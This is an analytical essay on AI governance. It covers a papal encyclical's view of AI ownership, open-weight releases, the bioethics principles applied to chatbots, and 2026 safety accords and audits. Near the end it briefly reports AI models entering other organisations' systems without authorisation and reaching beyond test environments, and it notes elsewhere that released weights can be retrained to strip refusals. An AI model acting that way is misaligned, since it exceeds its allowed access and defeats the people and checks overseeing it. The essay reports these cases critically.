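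Pius XI saw a danger in private economic power as well as in the state. He condemned an "economic dictatorship" of a few people who controlled credit, and he accepted that some kinds of property carry too much power to be left in private hands. He relied on subsidiarity to protect families and associations from the state, and on public authority to restrain the financiers. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV applies subsidiarity to private powers as well.

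### Algorithms as goods meant for all

Leo XIV's argument about property, in paragraphs 65 to 67, has five steps:

1. Everyone has a right to use the earth's goods, and private property is subordinate to that right.
2. The principle covers immaterial and cultural goods as well as material ones.
3. Patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data belong among these goods, because the wealth of nations increasingly depends on knowledge and technology.
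4. A few owners hold them, without adequate sharing and access.
5. The present distribution therefore contradicts the universal destination of goods.

The principle covered immaterial goods before the encyclical. The Vatican's compendium of social doctrine (2006) described people as indebted to society for its scientific and technical knowledge. CSSR News' *The universal destination of goods (CDSC, nn. 171-184)* (2026), published two months before the encyclical, listed technologies and knowledge among the goods that should benefit everyone. Bradley and Brugger (2019), in *The Universal Destination of the World's Resources*, count the principle among the Church's most consistent doctrines and mention its "extension to new matters". However, Pinheiro (2026), in *Freedom and Responsibility*, written for the free-market Acton Institute, sees a development because Leo XIV ranks the principle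 alongside dignity, the common good, subsidiarity and solidarity.

Adding algorithms is harder to justify, because the traditional case depends on no human being having made the land, whereas engineers did make the algorithms. Pius XI held that people who work in their own name gain title to the new form they give a thing. Leo XIV answers in paragraph 108 that data "is the product of many contributors". The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse welcomes this answer and has argued independently that data comes from collective contributions and that its uses have public consequences. But this argument supports a claim for the people who contributed, and not obviously for a farmer who has never been online.

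The compendium's idea of a debt covers the farmer too, since every developer relies on mathematics and science that nobody alive can claim to have created. It is the better argument for sharing, but it applies equally to novels and medicines, so it does not settle how much an owner must share. Patents are already one compromise, in which inventors publish their inventions in return for the right to exclude others for a limited time.

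Critics have focused on the claim that a few owners hold these goods. The Washington think tank ITIF, in *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), replies that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek compete with Google and Meta despite lacking their stores of data, that several firms sell cloud computing, and that Amazon and AMD are ready to challenge Nvidia in chips. This is a fair objection to Leo XIV's phrase "the new monopolies of AI". But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that there are few owners and that access is inadequate, and three companies do dominate the cloud market.

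*Pope Leo, open source tech champion?*, from the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, raises a better objection, that anyone with a phone can already use ChatGPT or Gemini for free. That is a real gain by the doctrine's own standard, but a free account does not let its holder change the system's rules or keep the service after the company withdraws it. Leo XIV's argument is weak if "access" means only use, but much stronger if it includes control.

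### Copies, chips and electricity

Economists call land and water rival goods because one person's use leaves less for others. Sharing them means dividing them or limiting what each person takes. The weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, are not rival, because a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. An owner who withholds weights therefore cannot argue that other users would wear them out. The main economic reason to exclude people is that developers need to recover the cost of training, which supports exclusive control for some years more easily than permanent control.

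Model weights are of little use without chips and electricity, which are rival goods. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. But to run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold nearly all of it in fast memory, which takes ten specialised chips if each holds 100 gigabytes. A village school could download the model in a day and still lack the hardware to run it. The Consumer Choice Center's point that people can run open models on equipment they already own applies only to small models.

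"Shared use" means different things for different goods. For weights it means permission to copy, and the dispute is over who should get it and when. For chips and power it means allocation, for instance through public computing centres, reserved time for universities or a ban on cloud companies favouring their own products. Another possibility is to spread ownership. This idea, from Noema's *Pope Leo*, was presented at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences as an update of Leo XIII's wish that as many people as possible should own capital. Citizens with shares in data centres would earn income from them, and a government would find it harder to take away their property than to cut a benefit.

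Data can be copied as easily as model weights, but copying it can harm the people it describes, so free copying cannot be the rule. Leo XIV asks for creative ways to manage data as a "common or shared good" but does not describe one. Risse's main criticism is that the encyclical is rich in principles but short on institutions, and he would have liked it to consider how a common-good model for data would work.

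### Releasing model weights

Paragraphs 65 to 76 do not mention open weights, the practice of publishing a trained model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. This practice is the most literal way to carry out paragraph 67. The Consumer Choice Center calls such models "quite literally a universal destination of goods", citing Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Z.AI's GLM-5.1 and Google's Gemma. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison judged that a newer open model, Kimi K3, could compete with the leading proprietary models. According to Willison (2026), almost every big name in AI signed public letters that month about open weights and American leadership.

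The case for open release is about power as well as access. In *Subsidiarity*, Scheirer (2026), a computer scientist at Notre Dame, argues that truly open-source AI would let a parent switch off a system's ability to do a child's homework. A school or diocese with its own copy can set its own rules, and no company can cut it off. However, openness brings less transparency than its supporters often claim. The Consumer Choice Center suggests that sceptics can inspect the code, but the code is short and reveals little, because a model's behaviour depends on its weights, which even its makers only partly understand.

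The case against release is that nobody can undo it. A company that hosts a model can ban an abusive user, fix a fault or withdraw the model altogether. Once others have the file, the developer can do none of this, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that released models cannot be recalled but accepted that they help research and innovation. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it would give that help to everyone, including the few who would use it.

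Both sides rely on the fact that no one can recall the weights, which protects both the school and the attacker from the company.

The Catholic principles give some guidance, but not all of it favours openness. If property exists to protect goods so that they serve everyone, a developer who withholds a dangerous model may be doing what an owner should. Subsidiarity does not require local control, since Pius XI accepted that some tasks now need large associations, and no parish can defend itself against a pandemic. In paragraph 110, Leo XIV wants to free technology from monopolistic control and to end the race for ever more powerful algorithms. Publishing weights weakens monopolies, but it may speed up the race by giving competitors each other's best work.

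A company can also profit from keeping a model secret, so if it withholds one as too dangerous, it should have to show outsiders its evidence. This is one of the independent checks that Leo XIV demands. A proposed release should be judged against the models people can already get. Publishing a model weaker than those adds little risk, while publishing the first one with a dangerous ability adds a great deal. This test can fail over time, because each release makes the next look harmless by comparison.

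Developers can also reduce the danger before they release a model. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported training models after removing material relevant to biological threats from the training text. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, with no loss of unrelated abilities, though they could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. If the method works at the largest scale, developers could share much more. It is less promising for hacking, which depends on the same skills as ordinary programming.

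### Companies above the state

Leo XIV's argument about power, in paragraphs 68 to 72, runs as follows:

1. Higher bodies must not take over the role of lower ones, and must support them.
2. A body counts as higher because of its actual power over people's lives, whatever its legal status.
3. In the digital world "the highest level is not the State" but large companies, which set the terms of access, visibility and economic opportunity.
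4. These companies may therefore not impose their decisions from above in an opaque and one-sided way. They owe people independent checks, transparent algorithms, equitable access to data and avenues for recourse.
5. States and transnational institutions must secure this through fair rules, so that schools, associations and local communities have a voice.

Leo XIV leaves the second step unstated, and most of the dispute is about it. ITIF argues that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit state power, and that private arrangements usually fit the principle better than regulation does. ITIF is largely right about the history of subsidiarity. But it reads *Quadragesimo Anno* as broadly praising arrangements in which firms enjoy "a certain monopoly privilege". In Pius XI's text, the privilege is the sole right of officially recognised syndicates of workers or employers to represent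 an occupation, and he then reports that some feared the state was taking over.

Defenders of the extension reply that subsidiarity was never only about the state. The Martens Centre's *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a think tank close to Europe's Christian democratic parties, describes the principle's goal as participation and argues that Christian democrats must resist excessive concentration in markets as well as in government. The Jesuit Social Research Institute's *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity* rejects using the principle to justify cuts to American welfare programmes. Pius XI's wording supports them, because he wrote of a "higher association" and not only of the state.

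The defenders, however, overlook that a company's users are its customers, not its members. A family belongs to a town and a town to a state, so each level answers to its members. Under subsidiarity, a company can hand back decisions about use, such as what a model may discuss with children or which values it applies by default, but not the training of large models, which no school ever did. The demands in paragraph 71 mostly concern accountability, which matters but leaves those decisions with the company. Paragraph 109 comes closer, because Leo XIV wants communities to make choices and corrections as well as monitor standards that others have set.

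Mercer (2026), in *Subsidiarity*, adds that people violate the principle themselves when they willingly hand their thinking to an AI system. This is a reasonable warning to individuals, but it should not excuse a company that designs a product to encourage the habit.

If companies do stand above the state, it is unclear how states could enforce rules against them. Political Theology's *Disinterest Is Not a Virtue* points out that Leo XIV keeps the state as guarantor of the common good but also names a power above it, and never reconciles the two. The contradiction is smaller if "highest" refers to influence over daily life, because a company can reach more people than any government and still have to obey a court. But a state that buys AI, taxes it and pays for its social costs is a poor judge of disputes about it. The essay proposes a new body with no financial stake, modelled on the Red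 Cross, and acknowledges that the body's right to judge would need explaining.

Libertarians draw the opposite lesson. *Magnifica Humanitas, AI, and the State*, published in Mises Wire, argues that regulation makes concentrated power legal and permanent, and prefers that thousands of actors shape AI with nobody in control. Open weights come close to that arrangement and share its weakness, since nobody can stop a single actor from doing great harm.

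### What can bind a company

In paragraph 63 of his encyclical, Leo XIV gives the state responsibility for the common good. Most states also accept this duty in some form in their constitutions, and citizens can invoke it in court or at elections. A company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders. Catholic teaching holds that companies still have moral duties, because ownership has a social function, but those duties do not give users anyone to appeal to. At the encyclical's launch, Chris Olah of Anthropic conceded that every leading AI lab works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* (2026), which recalls the Church's mishandling of sexual abuse, argues from this admission that AI companies cannot regulate themselves.

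Some companies write a public purpose into their charters. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a teacher or a town without such a stake cannot.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, the constitutional theorists Tapia and Welikala warn that a constitution that constrains only the state may not reach the systems that increasingly govern everyday life. Ordinary legislation can fill part of that gap by binding companies from outside. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits, open data to vetted researchers and handle users' complaints, which closely matches the list in paragraph 71. In December 2025 the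 European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. A regulator can apply rules this specific, but would not know what to order if told only to direct a model "toward the common good".

Such rules need willing lawmakers and people to press for them. Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) criticises Leo XIV for clearly identifying structural injustice but not the organised forces that could confront it, and contrasts him with Pope Francis, who cultivated unions and popular movements. Risse makes a similar comparison with Leo XIII, who endorsed unions as a concrete answer to industrial capital. The schools, universities and churches to which Leo XIV wants to give a voice have no equivalent of a strike. But they buy software, and a large group of them buying together could refuse any system whose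 rules they cannot change.

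## The four principles of bioethics

Much of modern medical ethics starts from a patient's power to refuse treatment. Beauchamp and Childress set that power beside three other demands on doctors in 1979, and since 2018 their four principles have also supplied much of the vocabulary of AI ethics. But a patient can refuse an operation alone, while a school that turns down a software contract has little effect unless other schools do the same.

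### What the principles require

Respect for autonomy protects choices that a person makes intentionally, with understanding and free of controlling influences, according to the American ethicist Thomas McCormick in *Principles of Bioethics*. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* divides the duty into a negative side, that nobody may constrain such choices, and a positive side, that a doctor must disclose information and check that the patient understands it. Informed consent is the main rule that doctors draw from this principle.

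Non-maleficence is the duty not to harm people or carelessly expose them to unreasonable risk. Beneficence is the duty to prevent harm, remove it and do good. The Belmont Report treated the two as one principle. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, Beauchamp and Childress separated them because they thought duties not to injure people were more stringent than duties to benefit them. For example, a doctor must not injure anyone, but may choose whom to take on as a patient and has a strict duty to benefit only those patients.

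Justice requires a fair distribution of care and its costs, but the principle does not specify a standard of fairness. McCormick lists six that societies use: equal shares, need, effort, contribution, merit and what people can buy on the market.

In a 2023 course summary for the Society of Apothecaries in London, the British doctor and philosopher Raanan Gillon adds a concern for scope to the four principles, meaning to whom or what a person owes these duties, and to what extent. People in hospitals rarely ask this because the answer is usually obvious.

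None of the four principles outranks the others. Each is a *prima facie* duty, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for a duty that binds unless a stronger one conflicts with it. Reaching a verdict from such duties takes specification and balancing. Specification makes a principle precise enough to act on. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) quotes an example from Beauchamp and Childress in which "respect autonomy" becomes a rule to follow competent patients' advance directives if they later become incompetent. Balancing means deciding which duty prevails when two still conflict. Their example is a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library when a patient needs her. She considers how urgent each need is, whether the library can wait and whether a colleague could step in, and she stays if the patient is likely to die without her.

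Whoever does this then checks the result against other principles and firm judgements, and revises whichever fits worst until they all fit together. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium.

### A refused transfusion

McCormick's best example is an adult Jehovah's Witness who is bleeding, will probably die without a transfusion, and refuses one because Witnesses believe it is wrong to accept blood.

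The doctor first establishes whether the patient refusing a transfusion is an adult, can reason, is under no pressure from others, and understands that refusal probably means death. If so, respect for autonomy becomes the rule that a doctor may not transfuse a competent, fully informed adult who has refused. Beneficence becomes a duty to give the blood that would save the patient's life. Non-maleficence is less clear, because the patient regards the transfusion as a spiritual harm. Justice has little bearing if the hospital has enough blood.

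Autonomy and beneficence now conflict, and the doctor gives autonomy more weight. McCormick acknowledges that community practice and the law on religious freedom, not just the four principles, inform this choice.

If the patient is ten years old and the parents refuse the blood, the verdict is the opposite. In Washington and other American states, a doctor can ask a judge to override the parents, because the child cannot yet make the choice that autonomy protects. If an unconscious adult arrives with no known wishes, doctors presume that a reasonable person would want treatment and give the blood. The method handles all three cases well only because the doctor can find out which one applies.

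### A question about nosebleeds

Suppose someone writes to a general-purpose chatbot late at night. They take blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat, have had nosebleeds for two days, and want to know whether they can stop the medication. Stopping could lead to a stroke, and continuing could be dangerous if the bleeding is heavy. Assume that the model knows as much medicine as a good doctor.

The first problem is establishing the facts. A doctor can look at the patient, measure blood pressure and check the record. The chatbot can ask questions, and some users connect their medical records, but it generally cannot verify the answers. The user may be asking about a parent who has not said they want advice, or may be fifteen. Age alone reversed the verdict on the transfusion. Age checks and access to records could remove much of this difficulty, but users would lose some privacy.

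The four principles assume it is already clear who owes a duty to whom, which is harder to determine for AI than for medicine. A doctor who accepts a patient takes on the duty to benefit that person. A chatbot company accepts everyone who opens an account, but its terms usually disclaim medical advice. The duty to benefit a user might fall on the company that trained the model, on the firm that built an app with it, or on nobody until a clinician is involved.

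Specification also works differently for AI. A hospital can leave hard cases to the doctor on duty, but a company must decide in advance how its model should respond to a question it will receive many times. The model may adapt to each user, but only within that policy, so much of the balancing happens before any patient is involved.

Suppose 100,000 people ask about stopping these tablets. Compared with a bare instruction to call a doctor, a detailed answer saves 300 of them from serious harm and misleads 20 others into it. When a patient has surgery for an infected appendix, the person who bears the risk also avoids the rupture, but here the 20 and the 300 are different people. The choice depends on how much worse, if at all, it is to injure someone than to fail to help. The detailed answer is clearly better if the two count equally, but worse if each injury counts as much as 20 failures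 to help. Beauchamp and Childress give no ratio for weighing one against the other.

To break ties, Braus proposes reducing unnecessary suffering as far as possible and never trading one person's suffering for another's happiness. This rules out accepting injuries to please shareholders, but it helps less with the nosebleeds, where there is suffering on both sides.

Medicine has a way to handle such numbers. Regulators approve vaccines and over-the-counter drugs knowing that a few users will be harmed, because each person's odds improve and because the regulators hold trial data and can withdraw the product. A health chatbot resembles those products more than it resembles a family doctor. This suggests that chatbots could be tested before release and monitored afterwards, but the rules would come from drug regulation, while principlism would supply the purpose of the testing.

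### How the principles reached AI ethics

The four principles reached AI ethics mainly through AI4People, a European initiative launched in February 2018 with a scientific committee of twelve experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In the paper *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared 47 principles from six statements on AI, including a declaration from Montreal and a report by a House of Lords committee. They sorted the 47 under the four bioethics principles and concluded that the four "adapt surprisingly well" to AI but are incomplete.

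The principles changed meaning when they moved from medicine to AI. In medicine, patients usually lose autonomy against their will, through illness or incapacity. With AI, people hand over decisions willingly, so the group redefined autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back. Non-maleficence grew to include privacy, security and caution about how capable AI should become. The group found it unclear whether the warnings applied to developers or to the technology, to "Frankenstein or his monster". It also asked whether people are the patient receiving AI or the doctor prescribing it, and answered that they could be either, depending on who they are, because a small number of people design systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. The chatbot case stalls on the same question about scope.

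The group used the term "explicability" for what the four principles left out. It covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability).

Floridi and Cowls (2019) restated the scheme more cautiously in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They acknowledged that the documents often used similar terms to mean different things, and that all six came from global initiatives or Western democracies. They also reported that the European Commission's expert group on AI had largely adopted the five principles, and that the group's guidelines had influenced a recommendation by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, that reached 42 countries. This spread is weak evidence that the framework is right, since Floridi chaired AI4People and also sat on the Commission's group.

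In a broader test the same year, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tried to find every published AI ethics guideline. They took 27 documents from existing lists, 28 from Google searches and 17 by following references, then added 12 that appeared before they stopped searching in April 2019, for a total of 84. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then grouped the tags into eleven principles. Governments and companies had each written about a fifth of the documents. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

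The survey found no principle common to all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half, namely transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy.

| Principle | In the clinic | In AI4People's reading | Guidelines that mention it, of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Accepting or refusing treatment | Choosing what to delegate, and taking it back | 34 |
| Beneficence | Helping one's own patients | Well-being of people and the planet | 41 |
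| Non-maleficence | Not injuring patients | Privacy, security, caution about capabilities | 60 |
| Justice | Fair access to care | Shared benefits, no unfair discrimination | 68 |
| Explicability | Not a separate principle | Intelligibility and accountability | 73 (transparency), 60 (responsibility) |

The counts cast doubt on the idea that bioethics supplied the core of AI ethics. Only two of its four principles appear in more than half of the documents, and autonomy, the one most associated with modern medicine, appears in far fewer. The most frequent theme is one that bioethics had not listed separately. Counting mentions is a crude measure, though, because a document can respect autonomy without using the word.

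Jobin and colleagues also found that documents naming the same principles disagreed about what those principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. Some recommended larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while others recommended giving individuals more control over their data, and few explained how to choose between these approaches. In principlism's terms, the guidelines listed duties but mostly left out specification and balancing. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a later review of 200 documents, found most of them generic and non-binding.

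### Whether explicability is a principle

A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why people wanted a fifth principle. It learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthma patients who were in great danger. Doctors could catch this error because the model was readable, but they might miss many similar errors in a less readable one.

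Critics accept all this but deny that it calls for a new principle. Frank Ursin and two colleagues, writing about radiology, argued that the existing four already yield every duty to explain. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to explain how they reached a diagnosis, because patients need that explanation to decide. Developers must make systems open to inspection so that doctors can prevent harm. Justice requires that patients be able to understand and contest a decision. On this view, explicability matters only as a means, and a principle should state something that matters in itself.

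*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) replies that the critics ask too much of a principle. Principlism originally placed its principles between the most general moral norms and the practical demands of medicine, so people who disagreed about Kant or utilitarianism could still accept them. Explicability is also intermediate, because it connects technical requirements for AI with what several moral theories demand. Explicability is a principle about the other principles, but so was the "mutuality principle" that Joseph DeMarco proposed for bioethics in 2005, which told doctors to look for ways to honour every value at once.

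The reply is fair to the early history. *Principled effects*, a study of the book's influence, also reports that Beauchamp and Childress call their approach "mid-level", below the grand theories. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for applying the four principles to AI. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* argues that they transfer because they are the most general norms of common morality, the moral beliefs that people everywhere share, and so belong to no single profession. Childress and Beauchamp (2021), in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, also ground their framework in common morality. If a principle has to be a general norm of this kind, the original four apply easily outside medicine, but explicability hardly qualifies because it only makes sense for opaque machines. If principles are links built for a particular practice, explicability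 qualifies, and the other four need a new argument before anyone applies them outside medicine.

Calling explicability a principle may make little difference in practice. Suppose an opaque system misses 4 cancers in every 1,000 scans that contain one, and a readable system misses 7. If explicability matters only because it serves the other principles, a hospital with good trial evidence should normally choose the opaque system. The three extra missed cancers could be justified only if explicability had weight of its own. Its defenders describe it as an enabling principle, so they also have little reason to accept the extra misses. There is a precedent in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked.

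Another objection is that demanding explanations from machines is a double standard, because doctors cannot always explain their own judgements. The 2023 paper answers that a doctor's decision can be explained by her social environment, such as her training and professional norms, and that AI has no equivalent. This answer works better for accountability than for intelligibility. Knowing where a radiologist trained shows who certified her and who can discipline her, but not why she overlooked a shadow. Accountability also matters more in the chatbot case, where the difficulty was deciding who owes the duty. The principle of explicability calls for someone to be accountable but does not settle who.

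### A checklist without a theory

Bioethicists argued over the method long before AI. In 1990 K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that the principles were at best a checklist of things worth remembering. In a passage that Braus quotes, they argued that no moral theory ties the principles together, so they provide "no unified guide to action". Someone who works through the list still needs values from elsewhere to reach a decision. McCormick also cites Gert's complaint that there is no agreed method for resolving conflicts between the principles.

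Beauchamp and Childress replied that no theory has ever produced a complete system of norms for health care, and that some conflict and ambiguity are part of moral life. Gillon counts the lack of a ranking among the principles as an advantage, because cultures differ on how much weight to give the individual. This is reasonable in a hospital, where ethics committees, courts and colleagues settle what the principles leave open. Mittelstadt's comparison of medicine with AI development suggests that AI development lacks much of that support.

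Two later criticisms are more fundamental. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying or balancing the principles requires a view of what is good and bad for people, which principlism does not provide. The Witness case supports this, since one must first decide whether a forbidden transfusion counts as a harm. Furlan, in *Principlism, uncodifiability and the problem of specification*, examines the claim that no set of rules, however specific, can fully capture morality. This is a bigger problem for a company that tries to write its rules before the conversations begin than for doctors, who use judgement when the rules don't settle a case.

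Heuser, Steil and Salloch reached a similar conclusion about AI that supports decisions in health care in *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (2025). They argue that principles alone do not make a system ethical, because moral life consists of shared practices and is not simply a matter of control. They want developers to also use judgement that is sensitive to those practices. For example, a ward nurse may know that a certain patient says "I'm fine" when he is frightened, and no principle contains that knowledge. Their advice suits a tool for one clinic, whose staff can describe how they work. It is less useful to the maker of a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, who don't share one way of being ill or asking for help.

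### What official guidance keeps

In January 2024, the World Health Organization released guidance on large multi-modal models, the kind behind today's chatbots, based on six principles it had adopted in 2021. The WHO kept autonomy, combined beneficence and non-maleficence into the promotion of well-being, safety and the public interest, much as the Belmont Report had combined them, and recast justice as inclusiveness and equity. It split explicability into two principles, transparency and responsibility, and added a sixth, that AI should be responsive and sustainable. The WHO thus included explicability, a disputed addition to the four principles, without addressing the dispute. The guidance also recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models intended for health care, and that they require independent audits after release.

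In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published more practical guidance, with seven elements of responsible AI use. These include telling patients about AI, monitoring its quality, reporting safety events and checking for bias. The guidance does not use the four principles as headings, but each of these tasks serves at least one of them. It is for organisations that deliver care, so it does not cover a person at home who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a nosebleed.

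## Professional duty

A doctor who gave careless advice about a nosebleed could be sued, lose her hospital post and, in the worst case, lose her licence. An engineer who helped build a chatbot that gives the same advice would probably face none of these penalties. The four principles of bioethics apply equally well to the advice in both cases, but only medicine has ways to enforce them.

### Why the principles bind doctors

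Suppose a surgeon removing an appendix also takes out a healthy gallbladder without asking the patient. Her colleagues will recognise the wrong at once, because their training taught them the limits of a surgeon's permission. She cannot defend herself by saying it earned the hospital money. Medicine has an agreed aim, the patient's health, and she owes the patient a fiduciary duty, a duty to act in another person's interest. The hospital can bar her from its operating rooms, the patient can sue for malpractice, and the state medical board can suspend her licence, after which no hospital in the state may let her operate.

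*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) observes that high-level principles such as autonomy rarely feature explicitly in clinical decisions, because hospital policies and precedents already contain them. Medicine took a long time to reach this point. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, emphasised a paternalistic duty to do patients good, and respect for patients' own choices came much later. Some of the largest changes followed atrocities, including the Nazi experiments on prisoners, which led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Alabama syphilis study, which became known later.

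### Four things AI development lacked in 2019

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that principles work in medicine because of four supports, and that AI development lacked all of them:

1. **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, and nobody in AI development has the position of the patient, whose interests come first.
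2. **Professional history and norms.** Developers come from many disciplines, and there is no detailed account of what a good AI developer does.
3. **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** Every step from "be fair" to a design requirement needs its own justification, and the work costs money that companies may prefer not to spend.
4. **Legal and professional accountability.** A computing association can expel a member, who can then carry on working, because the job rarely requires a licence.

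He concluded that principles would probably do less for AI than they had for medicine, and that agreement on words like "fairness" hid disagreement about what to build.

Mittelstadt himself raises an objection to the first premise. Hospitals have to balance their budgets, and private companies develop many new treatments. He answers that strict regulation stops profit from overriding the patient's well-being. That is true, but it makes accountability more important than a shared aim. A drug company generally owes patients no fiduciary duty, and it runs trials because regulators would otherwise refuse to approve its products. Strong accountability can therefore largely substitute for a shared aim, and an AI industry without a common purpose could still be well governed. A shared aim is less likely to make up for weak accountability, because it doesn't protect patients from doctors who don't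 share it.

The evidence on written codes supports him. One study he cites found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a leading association of computer scientists, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes in general found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

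### What principles do without enforcement

In a 2022 reply to Mittelstadt, defenders of principles accepted that companies can use principles for "ethics washing" and that principles alone cannot govern AI. But they argued that he had overlooked how principles also shape a profession's culture. "Do no harm" doesn't settle what a doctor should do about assisted suicide, yet medical schools repeat it because it influences which problems doctors notice and which solutions they consider. Someone who thinks mainly about efficiency will design a diagnostic tool differently from someone who also thinks about who might be left out.

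On this view, culture matters for two reasons. No set of rules covers every decision, so people fall back on their values in the gaps. People also follow a rule more faithfully when they believe in its purpose. A doctor who privately thinks "doctor knows best" will get a signature on the consent form and stop there. The defenders therefore wanted both external rules and principles that make people willing to follow them.

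Most of this is compatible with Mittelstadt's evidence, since the meta-analysis also found that codes work inside a supportive culture. The defenders' historical claim, that the modern principles helped move medicine away from "doctor knows best", is weaker. In 1961, about 90 percent of doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By the late 1970s, 97 percent of doctors asked the same questions in Rochester, New York, preferred to tell them. That change came before Beauchamp and Childress published their book in 1979, in years when treatments were improving and courts were requiring doctors to disclose more. The principles probably gave a name to a change that was already under way. If AI follows the same course, outside pressure will have to come first.

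### The four gaps at the end of 2026

Methods have improved most. Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Each company tests its models for these abilities and commits to putting certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that has one. This is what Beauchamp and Childress call specification, because it turns "avoid harm" into a rule that somebody can check.

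Some developers have also adopted the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A regulator can reject an oil operator's safety case, whereas an AI company usually decides whether to accept its own.

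Both methods mostly concern catastrophic hazards, so little has changed on fairness since Mittelstadt's paper. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas a surgeon may not lower her standards because another hospital has lowered its own.

Professional norms have begun to form in response to incidents, as medical history would suggest. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models under test had reached beyond their test environments. These disclosures preceded the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign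 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026 and agreed, among other things, that their models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. In October the government's AI task force told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This norm is real but narrow, because it applies to companies and gives an individual developer little guidance on what to do when a manager wants to skip a test.

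The accord also sets out four layers of control for accountability. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to assess it, and have an independent committee of the board receive all the reports and see that problems are fixed. The accord set no dates, but the task force agreed on some with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place.

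These promises are weaker than they look. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no binding deadline for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

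The accord has no equivalent of the public board that inspects financial auditors. Congress created that board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed the previous year. Enron's auditors had approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors and have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. An auditor could still discover a great deal, and a company's board will find it harder to plead ignorance in court after receiving a damning report, but the public may never see that report.

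Some duties do have legal force. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which addresses one of Mittelstadt's complaints, that developers who put the public first would often suffer serious personal consequences. People harmed by a chatbot can sue under ordinary product liability law, though they have to fit their claims to rules developed for defective goods.

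Almost nothing has happened on licensing. Mittelstadt thought it odd that societies license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement, and proposed starting with the makers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. The precedent is discouraging, as an American licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013 and ended in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but American policy has since gone the other way. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order that lets developers give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models but gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. China comes closer to licensing, since its companies have had to pass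 a security assessment and register before offering chatbots to the public since 2023, but this licenses the service rather than the engineers who build it.

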